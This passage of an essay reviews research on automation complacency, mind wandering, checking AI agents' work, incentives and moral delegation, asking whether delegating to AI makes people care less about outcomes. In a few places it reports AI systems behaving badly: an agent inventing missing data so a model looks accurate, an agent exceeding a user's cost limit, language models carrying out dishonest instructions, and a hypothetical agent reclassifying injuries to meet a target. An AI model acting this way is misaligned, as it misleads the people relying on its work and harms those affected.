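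Reports from real flights are consistent with this. Debra Jones and Mica Endsley studied 143 incidents in which crews had lost track of their situation, and Gawron notes that the main problem was failure to monitor. The most common reason was distraction by another task, which Jones and Endsley counted separately from relying too much on automation. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami thought a problem with a landing-gear light endangered the aircraft. They were so absorbed in the faulty light that none of them noticed the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude. The jet crashed in the Everglades, killing about 100 people, including both pilots.

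Some people are more prone to complacency than others, but this doesn't necessarily mean they care less. In a NASA study by Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues (2001), which Gawron summarises, 40 students filled in a questionnaire about their trust in everyday automation, such as cash machines, and then did the three flying tasks. Those who scored high for "complacency potential" were worse at catching the automation's failures. They were also worse at steering, which they did by hand, so the questionnaire had measured something besides trust in machines. The students' complacency scores correlated strongly (0.71) with how often they reported everyday lapses such as failing to notice a road sign. Absent-mindedness would explain all of these results, even if the students cared a great deal about doing well.

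None of these studies measured whether people cared about the outcome, and most gave them little to care about. The experiments therefore don't rule out that some people miss failures because they don't care. But a missed failure isn't enough to show that someone didn't care, because people miss the same failures when they are busy, when the automation never changes and when the display is poor.

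The same research makes it harder to excuse people who keep missing an AI's errors after learning that they do, because there are easy ways to miss fewer. They can set aside time only for checking, keep the raw data next to the machine's conclusion, and do more of the work themselves where a failure would do the most harm. A manager can't be blamed much for missing a fault while she is also answering the phone. But suppose the storeman shows her that she has let through most of the AI's wrong orders this year, and that one of them left the press without its guard. If she then keeps Friday mornings free for reading orders, she evidently minds. If she agrees that it is a shame but goes on approving orders during phone calls, she is choosing to be inattentive.

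## Where attention goes when a machine does the work

A manager who approves orders during phone calls is at least paying attention to the calls, which may matter more than the orders. Most experiments on complacency can't show whether she chose well, because researchers count the failures people missed without recording what those people were thinking about. She could spend the three hours a month she saves on the accident report working on the press or planning her holiday. People who promote automation usually promise that the time saved will go to something like the press, while critics of delegation expect it to go to something like the holiday.

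### What pilots think about

Airline pilots are good people to ask because automation has done much of their work for decades. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a simulated descent towards Kennedy airport in New York. The pilots had to cross one point at 16,000 feet and a later one at 6,000 feet and 250 knots. The flight computer steered the aircraft along the route throughout, but the pilots could choose between two levels of automation for the descent. At the higher level, the computer worked out when to start descending and how to slow down. At the lower level, the pilots worked this out themselves and dialled in each altitude and speed.

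Every two minutes, an experimenter asked what kind of thought the pilot was having. It could be about the task at hand, such as typing an entry into the flight computer, or about another part of the flight, such as which approach to the runway air traffic control might assign. It could also be about something unrelated to the flight, such as dinner, which psychologists call *task-unrelated thought* or mind wandering. The researchers collected eight answers from each pilot, for a total of 144.

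| Situation when the experimenter asked | Answers | Task at hand | Other thoughts about the flight | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Higher automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing a target altitude or speed | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the target | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |

With more automation, pilots thought less about the task at hand and more about the rest of the flight, as the designers of cockpit automation had hoped. They did not have more thoughts unrelated to the flight. Unrelated thoughts were more common when the flight was going to plan and rare when pilots were working the controls of the automation. Pilots reported them in 1 of 43 answers while using the controls, compared with 25 of 101 when their hands were off.

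The pilots let their minds wander when the flight needed little from them and kept their minds on it when it was going wrong, which is roughly how people who care about a flight should behave. The 7 percent is a rough figure, though, because pilots who were missing a target gave only 28 answers, two of them about something else.

The effect of automation is also uncertain because the pilots chose which level to use. A pilot who expects air traffic control to change its instructions may choose the lower level to avoid reprogramming the computer during the descent. The same expectation would keep the pilot's mind on the task, regardless of the level of automation. There were also only 24 answers at the lower level, so one different answer would have changed a percentage by about four points.

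The researchers warned that many of the "other thoughts about the flight" may have been about getting the automation to work, so they shouldn't all be counted as thoughts about the flight's purpose. Pilots had been told to include thoughts about what they might later have to enter into the flight computer. The researchers also didn't test whether pilots who thought ahead knew more about where they were.

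### Flying by hand

A later experiment by some of the same researchers seems to contradict this one, because more automation went with more mind wandering. The researchers told 16 pilots of the same type of aircraft which automation to use, instead of letting them choose. The pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20.0 percent of the time on autopilot, 11.7 percent when they steered by hand with guidance from the computer, and 6.9 percent when they steered by hand without it.

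The results differ mainly because the experiments defined "less automation" differently. In the first experiment, the computer steered at both levels, and pilots at the lower level only had to plan the descent and dial in numbers. Of all 144 answers, 18 percent were about something else, close to the figure for autopilot in the later experiment. Flying by hand is much more demanding because a pilot has to keep reading the instruments and correcting the aircraft. Pilots' minds probably start to wander once a machine takes over that constant work, and wander little more if it also plans the descent.

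Because the researchers chose the automation, the later experiment is better evidence that automation causes mind wandering. But the pilots used the autopilot only for the arrival, and they also hand-flew approaches and aborted landings, which are busier. If the percentages cover all of those flights, some of the gap may come from what the pilots were doing rather than the automation.

This result gives critics some support, because when the autopilot freed the pilots' attention, some of it went to things unrelated to the flight. It doesn't show whether the pilots also cared less about the flight. Earlier research found that mind wandering took up about 30 percent of people's waking lives, so even on autopilot these pilots reported less of it than most people do on an ordinary day. But they knew an experimenter was sitting behind them, and their minds might have wandered more over the Pacific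 at night.

### Watching someone else fly

After the 1972 crash in the Everglades, airlines made one pilot responsible for flying and the other for monitoring. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) tested how well pilots monitor. The monitoring pilot had to speak up as the aircraft neared each assigned altitude. The pilots missed 35 of these 142 callouts, and only one pilot made all nine of their own. This is not independent evidence, because Casner and Schooler had both worked on the two earlier experiments and used the same 16 pilots as in the comparison with flying by hand.

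These pilots did no worse at the end of a flight segment than at the start, although long, dull watches tend to wear people down. Segments lasted only about 16 minutes, and other jobs, such as answering air traffic control and helping the other pilot, kept interrupting the monitoring. The success rate was 42 percent when a pilot was talking or using the equipment as a callout came due, compared with 82 percent otherwise. Pilots therefore sometimes failed at monitoring because they were busy with other work the flight needed.

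Monitoring pilots reported unrelated thoughts 36 percent of the times they were asked. The figure was 43 percent during breaks between callouts and 30 percent when a callout was coming up, so they seem to have saved some of their daydreaming for safer moments, which required keeping some track of the flight. But on arrivals, where callouts came with few breaks between them, pilots who reported an unrelated thought soon after a callout was due had made the callout 68 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for those who reported thinking about the flight.

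The critics' strongest support in these experiments comes from comparing pilots' thoughts while flying and while monitoring. With the aircraft at its highest level of automation, pilots reported unrelated thoughts at 21 percent of questions when they were flying and 41 percent when they were monitoring. The two jobs looked almost the same, since in both the pilot mostly watched the same automation and had similar amounts of time to do it. Casner and Schooler suggest that being assigned to monitor may make pilots feel less involved in the flight.

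The pilot who is flying expects to make the next decision, which is a good reason to keep thinking about the flight even for someone who cares no more about it than the monitoring pilot does. The monitoring pilot's feeling of being less involved may therefore not be disengagement. Monitoring pilots' minds wandered no less when the other pilot was flying by hand, which is harder work and leaves more room for mistakes. This suggests that their own role mattered more than how much the machine was doing. If so, the manager could stay more attentive by keeping some decisions for herself, such as which machine to inspect next, even if the AI writes the whole report.

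Reminders to pay attention are a more common remedy. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, compared seven manufacturers' cars from around 2017 that could steer and control their speed but needed a driver to supervise. Most of the cars judged whether the driver was paying attention by signs such as a hand on the steering wheel. Only Cadillac used a camera pointed at the driver. A Tesla went through at least five further stages after its first warning, and after about 37 seconds it was slowing down with its hazard lights flashing. Such warnings can get a driver's hands back on the wheel without bringing their attention back to the road. An AI agent that asks for approval before each step has the same weakness, since people can click "approve" without reading.

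People also don't always spend the time they save with AI on the task's outcome. If an AI writes a doctor's notes, she might look at her patients instead of her keyboard, fit in two more appointments, or go home earlier. She would spend less time on notes in all three cases, so a trial would need other measures to show whether her patients got more attention, such as how long she listened to them or how well they understood her advice. A doctor who goes home earlier doesn't necessarily care less about her patients, especially if she was exhausted before.

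### Checking an AI agent's work

People who delegate to an AI agent are often in the monitoring pilot's position, except that they can leave the room. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One would give an agent a job, do something else and come back to look at what it had built. Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, worked. A third said that "you do not care what commands or outputs the AI is giving" as long as it achieves the goal. That person had lost interest in the process but still judged the work by its result.

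People can judge a result badly, though. In the experiment that followed, 36 people who knew the programming language Python each did six short tasks with an agent that wrote the code for them. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had an obvious fault that made the required tests fail. In the other two it had a silent fault that those tests didn't catch. In one of these, for example, the code was meant to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. The participants knew that the required tests covered only basic functions.

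Participants fixed the silent fault in only 28 of 71 attempts, though in 65 they did more checking than the rules required. In 23 attempts, the extra checks were too general to be much use, such as running the example they already had or asking the agent to review its own code. In 40, they tested something that could plausibly go wrong in that particular task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the fault. In five of these, the participant had the evidence on screen but didn't understand what it meant.

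So most of the people who missed a fault had tried to find out whether the code worked, as people who care normally do, but they often checked for the wrong things. Skill seems to have mattered. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though the groups had only six and seven people. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second round they were no more likely to do extra checks, but they fixed 51 percent of the silent faults, up from 28 percent, apparently because they chose better things to check for and understood more of what they found.

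People who fixed a silent fault could easily have looked less productive to an employer than those who missed it. They spent about 11 minutes on the task, compared with about six, and more of that time without typing, probably because they were reading and thinking. Confidence was also a poor guide to whether participants had fixed the fault. In 34 of the 43 attempts where it survived, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

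This is limited evidence about caring. The participants wore glasses that recorded where they looked, so some may have checked more carefully because researchers were watching. Also, nobody outside the laboratory was going to use the code.

Seeing an obvious fault brought participants' attention back, at least for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults when the obvious fault was in the task just before, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, people who delegate may not be able to rely on failures to keep them alert, because an AI that is usually right will follow almost every failure with a success, and one success may be enough to make people relax.

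### Feeling engaged and being involved

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) found that people who were comfortable delegating to AI tended to be more engaged in the task. The study involved 20 professionals at a large technology company, including designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. They had 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model that would predict which employees were going to leave a company, but the data didn't show who had left. Given only the task description, the agent tended to invent the missing information from the same figures it then used to make predictions. The resulting model looked about 90 percent accurate but was almost no help in predicting who would really leave.

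People who were more trusting and more comfortable with delegation beforehand felt more engaged in the task (a correlation of 0.62) and more confident in the result (0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid than anyone else's. Of the 15 participants who got as far as building a model, 11 had made this mistake or one like it, and none of the 11 noticed. Feeling engaged is therefore weak evidence of good work, and people who are happy to delegate a task can still feel engaged in it.

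How much people handed over mattered more than how they felt about it. Those who stayed more involved understood the finished work better (a correlation of 0.73) but completed less of it (−0.59). One designer sent the agent only two prompts and got everything the task required, but couldn't explain how any of it worked. Another spent the session asking the agent questions and finished nothing. They had half an hour for a job that applicants for a data science post normally had days to do, and they made different choices about whether to finish it or understand it. It would be unfair to say that either of them cared less.

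A manager who had to defend the model to her board would probably wish she had chosen to understand it. Several participants said they wanted to understand work they would have to answer for, and one linked this to presenting results to the company's leaders. For them, understanding the process was partly a way of looking after the outcome. The study was small and came from one company, so the paper presents these patterns as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

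People's plans also suggest that they want to check the result. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people at an Italian technical university, most of them computing students, judged an AI's answers to questions about short videos. After each answer, they chose what they would do with a similar task in future. In 230 of 392 cases they would use the AI and check its output, in 114 they would do without the AI, and in 48 they would hand the task over completely. Even when they gave the AI the highest possible trust rating, they chose to check its work in 37 of 64 cases.

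That would be good evidence that people who trust an AI still mean to look after the outcome, if people did what they said they would. But the professionals with the data on employees often didn't. Before the task, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues asked them how much control they usually kept when working with an AI, on a five-level scale. Of the 12 with less data science experience, seven kept less control than they had claimed, and none kept more. The task was unfamiliar to them, so some may have given up control because they didn't know what instructions to give. Practice may also have changed the students' choices. Over the seven videos, they became somewhat more willing to delegate completely, even after the researchers allowed for changes in trust.

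### Looking after the agent

The attention people save by delegating a task can also go to the machine that now does it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, collected 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described using it. They had a language model sort the posts by what mattered to the writer, which part of the agent the post was about, and whether the writer got what they wanted.

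Many of the posts were about what the agent could do by itself or whether it was reliable. But the researchers also found people unusually concerned with the conditions it worked under, such as what it cost, which files and accounts it could reach, what records it kept and when it had to ask permission. One user discovered that they were paying for the agent to check 48 times a day whether it had anything to do. Another had set an alert to keep the agent from running up costs by taking in too much text, and complained that it went over the limit anyway.

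These people had stopped doing the original task and taken on a new one, running the agent. Some of that work clearly serves the outcome. A person who keeps the agent away from their bank account, for instance, is protecting something they care about. Other people may spend a whole evening adjusting an agent to save ten minutes on a task, and may end up more interested in the agent than in what the task was for. The pilots who were thinking about their next entry in the flight computer could have been in either position.

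Supervising the agent often seems to have been frustrating. When people described watching over it and checking its work, they had usually not got what they wanted. By contrast, writers had got what they wanted in 68 percent of posts about how well the agent did a task. The figure was 35 percent for posts about what it cost them and 11 percent for posts about risks to their data or systems.

Some users were pleased to have time back, and one wrote that "giving OpenClaw a pair of hands has freed up my hands!" Few said what they did with the time, and we can't tell from the posts how common disengagement is. Someone who has stopped caring what their agent does, or whose agent quietly does a good job, has little reason to write about it on Reddit. The people who post are more likely to be enthusiasts or to have a problem, and some of them may have written many of the posts.

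### More code and fewer releases than expected

AI increased coding activity by as much as 180 percent, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Releases, the versions of a program that its makers publish for people to use, rose by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. We might expect much more finished software if programmers were using AI to get more of what they wanted, so a critic could say that they now produce code for its own sake and no longer care whether anyone uses it.

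There are more ordinary explanations. If the plant's press began stamping parts nearly three times as fast and the inspectors worked at their old pace, parts would pile up even if the inspectors cared about quality as much as before. In software, too, somebody has to decide what to build, then test, review and fix the code, and AI may have sped up these jobs much less than it has sped up writing code.

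Programmers may also put more code into each release, or try three versions of a feature and throw two away. They may write small programs for their own use and never publish them. Downloads also depend on other people, who have no more time to try new software than before.

Indifference might even have led to more releases. A programmer who doesn't care whether a program works can publish it as soon as the AI has finished, while one who cares may hold it back for weeks to test it. But a programmer who has lost interest may also never publish the code, and the totals don't distinguish that from a delay for testing. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to check whether anyone later went back to work on the unreleased code.

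## Whether people check more when more is at stake

A programmer who leaves code unreleased may be testing it or may have lost interest, and for months the two can look the same. Changing the stakes makes it easier to tell which is true. Suppose the plant manager has been sending out the AI's orders for spare parts unread. She may have lost interest only in the paperwork, or she may no longer care what the orders are for, and in an ordinary week her checking would look the same either way. Now suppose she learns that one of next week's orders is for the guard on the press. She should read that order if she still cares what the orders are for, but will probably send it out unread if she doesn't.

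Researchers can't put workers at risk of injury, so they raise the stakes by paying people for right answers or holding them accountable for their decisions. Both give people a selfish reason to check. If people then check more, this shows that those who have handed over part of a task can still be motivated to attend to it, but not that they care about anyone else. If they keep accepting an AI's mistakes even when it loses them money, then accepting its mistakes is poor evidence of indifference, because nearly everyone cares about their own money.

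### Answering for the result

In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied whether accountability reduces automation bias. One of the group's experiments, described in Skitka's NASA report *Automation*, gives an idea of how large this bias was. In it, 80 students flew simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they tracked their position on a map and watched four gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

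The aid gave no advice on six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave wrong advice, which students followed an average of 3.92 times. The two groups reported trying equally hard, and the students with the aid got more events right overall. These results give no sign that the students with the aid knew they had put in less effort, though people may exaggerate their own effort.

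In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This gives critics of delegation some support, because the students could have avoided at least some of the errors but did so only when they were held accountable.

Professional pilots responded differently. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes the simulator study in which every pilot who got a false fire warning shut down the engine. The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on how well they did. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects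 of accountability on automation bias*, by Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), likewise found less bias among people who felt accountable.

An airline pilot is already responsible for passengers, so an experimenter's request may have added very little. That would explain why holding people accountable worked on students but not on pilots. The link with felt accountability is harder to interpret, because Mosier and colleagues noticed it only afterwards and hadn't assigned any pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots might both feel accountable and check more. Still, the pilots who checked were the ones who felt accountable, as we would expect if caring leads people to check.

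### Paying for right answers

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had 114 people solve hard mazes with an AI that suggested the exit and was sometimes wrong. People earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when a maze was worth 50 cents. Everyone did both halves, so the difference can't be due to one group being more conscientious than the other.

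Half of the participants also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze, which made mistakes easier to see. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the drawing reduced overreliance by 2.47, while multiplying the bonus by fifty reduced it by 0.93. In a smaller experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the route turned blue wherever it went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. So people who accepted wrong answers in the other versions were probably avoiding a tedious search, and would have rejected the answer if they had known it was wrong.

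The evidence is more mixed for AI chatbots. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave people reasoning puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer and let them consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give right answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others.

In the last of the three experiments, 238 people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they got it right. Another 212 got neither the reward nor the feedback. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot.

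| Puzzle | Correct without reward and feedback | Correct with reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those with the reward rejected its answer 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for those without it. People with the reward also followed the chatbot's right answers slightly more often, as we would expect if they were examining its answers rather than simply becoming more suspicious of it.

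The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the stakes. People learned from the feedback that the chatbot was sometimes wrong, which would be a good reason to check it even if nothing were at stake. Separating the two effects would take two more groups, one given only the reward and the other only the feedback.

Shaw and Nave emphasise that people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers despite the reward, but the money they lost by doing so was their own. They were also about 82 percent confident in their answers when the chatbot was available, compared with 78 percent when it wasn't, and they were no less confident when it was wrong. Someone who feels sure of an answer sees little reason to check it, however much it is worth. The reward was also too small to make most people work hard at a puzzle.

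Having less time made little difference. In another of the experiments, half of the participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Those who consulted the chatbot accepted 72.3 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6 percent among people with unlimited time. If people had been deciding whether each check was worth the time, the limit should have made them check less. Perhaps most of them weren't checking much even without the limit.

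Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents these findings as important for anyone who manages people. But the most alarming figure may not apply at work. The people who accepted 80 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers earned nothing extra for being right, whereas an employee who sends a client a wrong number may lose the client.

In a 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, 319 people described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI in their jobs. Some said they thought critically about the AI's answers because they wanted good work or feared the consequences of a mistake, and some said they saw less need to when a task was unimportant. People who were more confident in the AI also reported less critical thinking. These findings are consistent with people adjusting their checking to the stakes,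 but they are self-reports, which can differ from what people do. For example, the professionals who built a model of employee departures with an AI agent often kept less control than they had said they usually did.

### Handing over what matters most

Experiments on memory have found that people often delegate the things that matter most. Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert (2023), in *Value-based routing of delayed intentions into brain-based versus external memory stores*, found that people preferred to set reminders for the most valuable things they had to do later. If people delegated mainly what they didn't care about, we would expect them to rely on their own memory for these.

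According to the University of Copenhagen's *Surprising news* (2022), 158 volunteers saw up to 12 numbered circles on a screen and had to remember to drag some to the left and others to the right. Some circles were worth ten times as much as the rest. When people could set reminders, they tended to set them for the valuable circles, and their memory for those improved by 18 percent. Their memory for the less valuable circles improved by 27 percent, even when they set no reminders for them, because they had more memory free for them.

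People who set reminders for valuable items were acting sensibly, since a reminder is much more reliable than memory. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, report that people doing a demanding version of this task typically remember 50 to 60 percent of the items unaided and 90 to 100 percent with reminders. *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) presents a model that reproduces the preference for setting reminders for valuable items. In the model, storing an item in memory uses limited capacity, whereas setting a reminder takes only a little physical effort. Making that effort to be sure of remembering an item is more worthwhile when the item is more valuable.

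Higher stakes don't always call for more personal attention. Someone who has to take a vital medicine at 3 p.m. should set an alarm, and it would be odd to accuse her of not caring about her health because she then stops thinking about the medicine. A person who hands an important decision to a very reliable AI could make the same defence. But an alarm only has to ring at the right time, and its user can easily tell whether it did. An AI agent also makes judgements, some of which its user may never see.

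People don't always hand over what matters most. *Age-Related Differences in Memory When Offloading Important Information* (2023) reports that younger adults were more likely to offload words they rated as less important. They may have trusted themselves to remember the words that mattered to them. Importance isn't the only factor. Gilbert and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's beliefs about their own memory predicted how many reminders they set, even though those beliefs were unrelated to how good their memory was. In experiments that award points for remembering, people also often chose reminders when their own memory would have earned them more. Someone who remembers 55 percent of items, for example, would earn more by relying on memory at 10 points an item than by using perfect reminders at 5 points an item.

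Relying on a reminder also changes what people think about. *Let it go* (Dupre and Ball, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 students sorted words from nonsense and also had to remember to respond to certain words that would appear later. Some students had no reminders. The others used reminders in a first session, then learned before a second session that they had either a 50 percent or a 100 percent chance of getting them again.

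During the wait in the second session, the experimenters asked students what they were thinking about. Students without reminders were thinking about the words they had to remember about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 31 percent for those who half expected reminders and about 15 percent for those who were certain of them. The students who were certain used the attention they saved to think more about the sorting, the other part of the experiment. They didn't daydream more than the others.

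When the experimenters broke their promise of reminders, students who had been certain of getting them responded correctly to only 15 percent of the words, compared with 29 percent for students who had never expected any. The students who expected reminders had managed 71 percent in the first session, when they did have them. They weren't careless, since they had good reason to believe the promise. But missing a dose of medicine is more serious than losing a few points in an experiment, so a person who cares about the dose should have a way to find out if her alarm fails. The university's article also advises people to back up their most important information.

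### Paying people to check a reliable AI

If an AI is almost always right, even a person who responds fully to the stakes may not check more when the stakes rise. Suppose one order in a thousand is faulty. By the checking formula, checking an order saves the manager an average of 9 cents when a wrong part costs $100 and 90 cents when it costs $1,000. A check takes $5 worth of her time, so she should skip it in both cases. An observer who saw her skip the check even when the stakes were ten times higher could easily mistake her for someone who didn't care.

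Employers face this problem when they pay people to review an AI's work. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider a reviewer whose employer can't see how hard she works. She can correct an AI's mistakes if she makes an effort, or simply submit what it produced. Suppose the employer pays her *R* for each correct result. The AI is wrong with probability *p*, and she catches its error with probability *q*(*e*) if she makes effort *e*. She works up to the point where

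*p* × *R* × q′(*e*) = c′(*e*)

Here q′(*e*) is how much a little more effort improves her chance of catching an error, and c′(*e*) is how much that extra effort burdens her. Her effort affects her pay only when the AI is wrong, so as *p* falls towards zero, the employer has to raise *R* without limit to keep her working equally hard. Yin and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with any payment based only on whether results are correct, including a bonus for high overall accuracy or for passing random spot checks.

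Suppose the plant pays a clerk for each order that goes out correct. He catches 90 percent of the faults in the orders he checks, and each check takes $5 worth of his time. If 12 percent of the AI's orders are faulty, the plant has to pay him at least $46 per correct order to make checking worth his time. If 2 percent are faulty, it has to pay about $278, and it pays this for nearly every order, although 98 percent would have been correct without a check.

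The solution that Yin and colleagues propose is to hide some deliberate mistakes among the AI's results and pay a bonus for correcting them. They call these "sentinel" tasks. If a fraction ρ of the tasks are sentinels and the bonus is *b*, the reviewer works up to the point where

ρ × *b* × q′(*e*) = c′(*e*)

In this simplest case, where the reviewer values every extra dollar equally, he has the same reason to make an effort whatever the AI's own error rate. If the plant put a hidden fault in one order in twenty, the clerk would check every order for a bonus of just over $111 per hidden fault he caught. He would catch 90 percent of them, so the bonuses would cost the plant about $5 per order on average. If 2 percent of orders had ordinary faults, the bonuses would be worth paying if a wrong part cost $1,000, but not if it cost $100.

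The scheme works only if reviewers cannot tell the deliberate mistakes from real ones. If every deliberate mistake were a wrong part number, the clerk would soon learn to check only part numbers. The plant would also have to keep its deliberate mistakes from reaching suppliers. Yin and colleagues assume that reviewers know how often mistakes occur and care only about pay and effort, so it is unclear how tired or distracted people would respond.

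The scheme would work even on a reviewer who didn't care at all about the plant, which is much of its appeal to an employer. But it also means we couldn't infer from his careful checking that he cared about the orders. We would learn more by watching how carefully he checked once the bonuses ended.

### Whose outcome is at stake

In most of these experiments, people who checked more protected their own pay or standing. People can delegate quite differently when the loss falls on somebody else. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, used a dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has to accept the division. Each divider had $10 and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by sending the recipient a payment code. About 35 percent of dividers chose to involve ChatGPT even though it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave significantly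 less than the others.

People with a more generous disposition were more likely to choose ChatGPT than selfish people were, as were people who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT simply attracted people who had already decided to be mean. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that dividers used it to make keeping the money feel less wrong. If they are right, these people cared enough about fairness to feel uncomfortable, but spent their time relieving the discomfort instead of giving the recipient more. Someone indifferent to fairness would have kept the money and gone home early.

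People let human agents make selfish choices for them long before they could delegate to AI. In *Self-interest through Delegation* (2010), John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber had people either divide money with a recipient themselves or hire an agent to do it. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The people who hired agents could leave the selfish choice to them instead of making it themselves.

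Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012) found that people also delegate to avoid punishment. Participants could choose between a fair and an unfair division or pass the choice to someone else, and the recipients could then punish either of them. When the other person chose the unfair division, much of the blame shifted to that person, and the chance of avoiding punishment was a powerful reason to delegate. This is a problem for the accountability experiments too, because someone made answerable for a result may try to pass the responsibility to someone else rather than check the result more carefully.

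In die-rolling experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Köbis and colleagues measured how people's honesty varied with the kind of instructions they gave a machine. Participants earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the numbers themselves, about 75 percent when they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report, and 12 to 16 percent when they only had to set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

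Someone who writes a rule that reports a two as a six can hardly avoid seeing that it is a lie, while someone who asks for more profit can leave the misreporting to the machine and not think about it. Some participants may also have assumed that choosing profit was acceptable because the experimenters offered it as a goal. But the gap between rules and goals is so large that this assumption probably doesn't explain all of it.

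In other experiments in the same paper, people gave instructions in ordinary language to human agents or to AI language models. They didn't always ask the AI to cheat more than they asked other people to, but the AI was far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. An AI that simply obeys removes a check on the person delegating, because a human assistant might refuse or at least ask an awkward question that makes her think about what she wanted.

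These results show a weakness in the test that varies the stakes. The people who set the machine's goal to profit still cared about the outcome. If the payment had been ten times larger, they might well have watched the machine more closely to make sure it reported high numbers. They would have passed the test, but their extra checking would have done nothing for the people whose money they were taking. Someone who checks more as the stakes rise evidently cares about something, but we have to look at what she checks to find out what it is.

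The view that only results matter also has a serious problem. If "the result" means only what a person asked for, she can get it without ever learning that someone was hurt. The view is much easier to defend if the result includes everything that happens to people along the way, but then she can't ignore the process altogether. She has to know enough about the steps to find out whether any of them harms someone, though she doesn't have to follow every one.

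Suppose a plant manager tells an AI agent to halve the number of recorded hand injuries by December, and it does so by recording the smaller cuts as first aid. She may have checked the figure every week, and more often as her bonus approached. If she cares about whether workers are getting hurt, she will also want to know how the number fell, and she could find out by asking them.

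## Motivation after a goal or task is handed over

The plant manager who told an agent to halve the recorded injuries chose that target herself, but she could have let the AI choose it too. On the causal reading, delegating gradually makes people stop wanting the result. Experiments on checking can't show this directly, because they measure what people do about errors, not what they want. A few other experiments come closer by recording how much people say they want something, or how hard they work for it, after an AI or another person has helped them.

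### Goals that an AI wrote

The most direct evidence comes from Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*. They recruited 470 American adults who hadn't yet made New Year's resolutions and asked each to write at least 100 words about the past year. Some, chosen at random, then wrote three goals for themselves. The others received three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had based on what they wrote, and retyped them word for word so that both groups did some typing.

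All the goals were supposed to be "SMART", a management acronym for specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The goals the AI wrote scored much higher by that standard. Another AI model did the scoring, and human raters who scored 90 of the goals agreed with it. But people were less attached to the goals the AI wrote and did less to act on them.

| Measure | People with their own goals | People with the AI's goals |
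|---|---|---|
| SMART quality (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Feeling that the goals are one's own (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment to achieving them (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| "This goal reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Feeling capable of achieving them (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Acted on at least two goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The AI's goals scored 2.26 standard deviations higher on quality, but 1.38 lower on ownership, 1.19 lower on commitment and 1.13 lower on importance. These are very large differences for a psychology experiment. The figures for action are less certain because they come from self-reports by the 332 people who answered a second survey.

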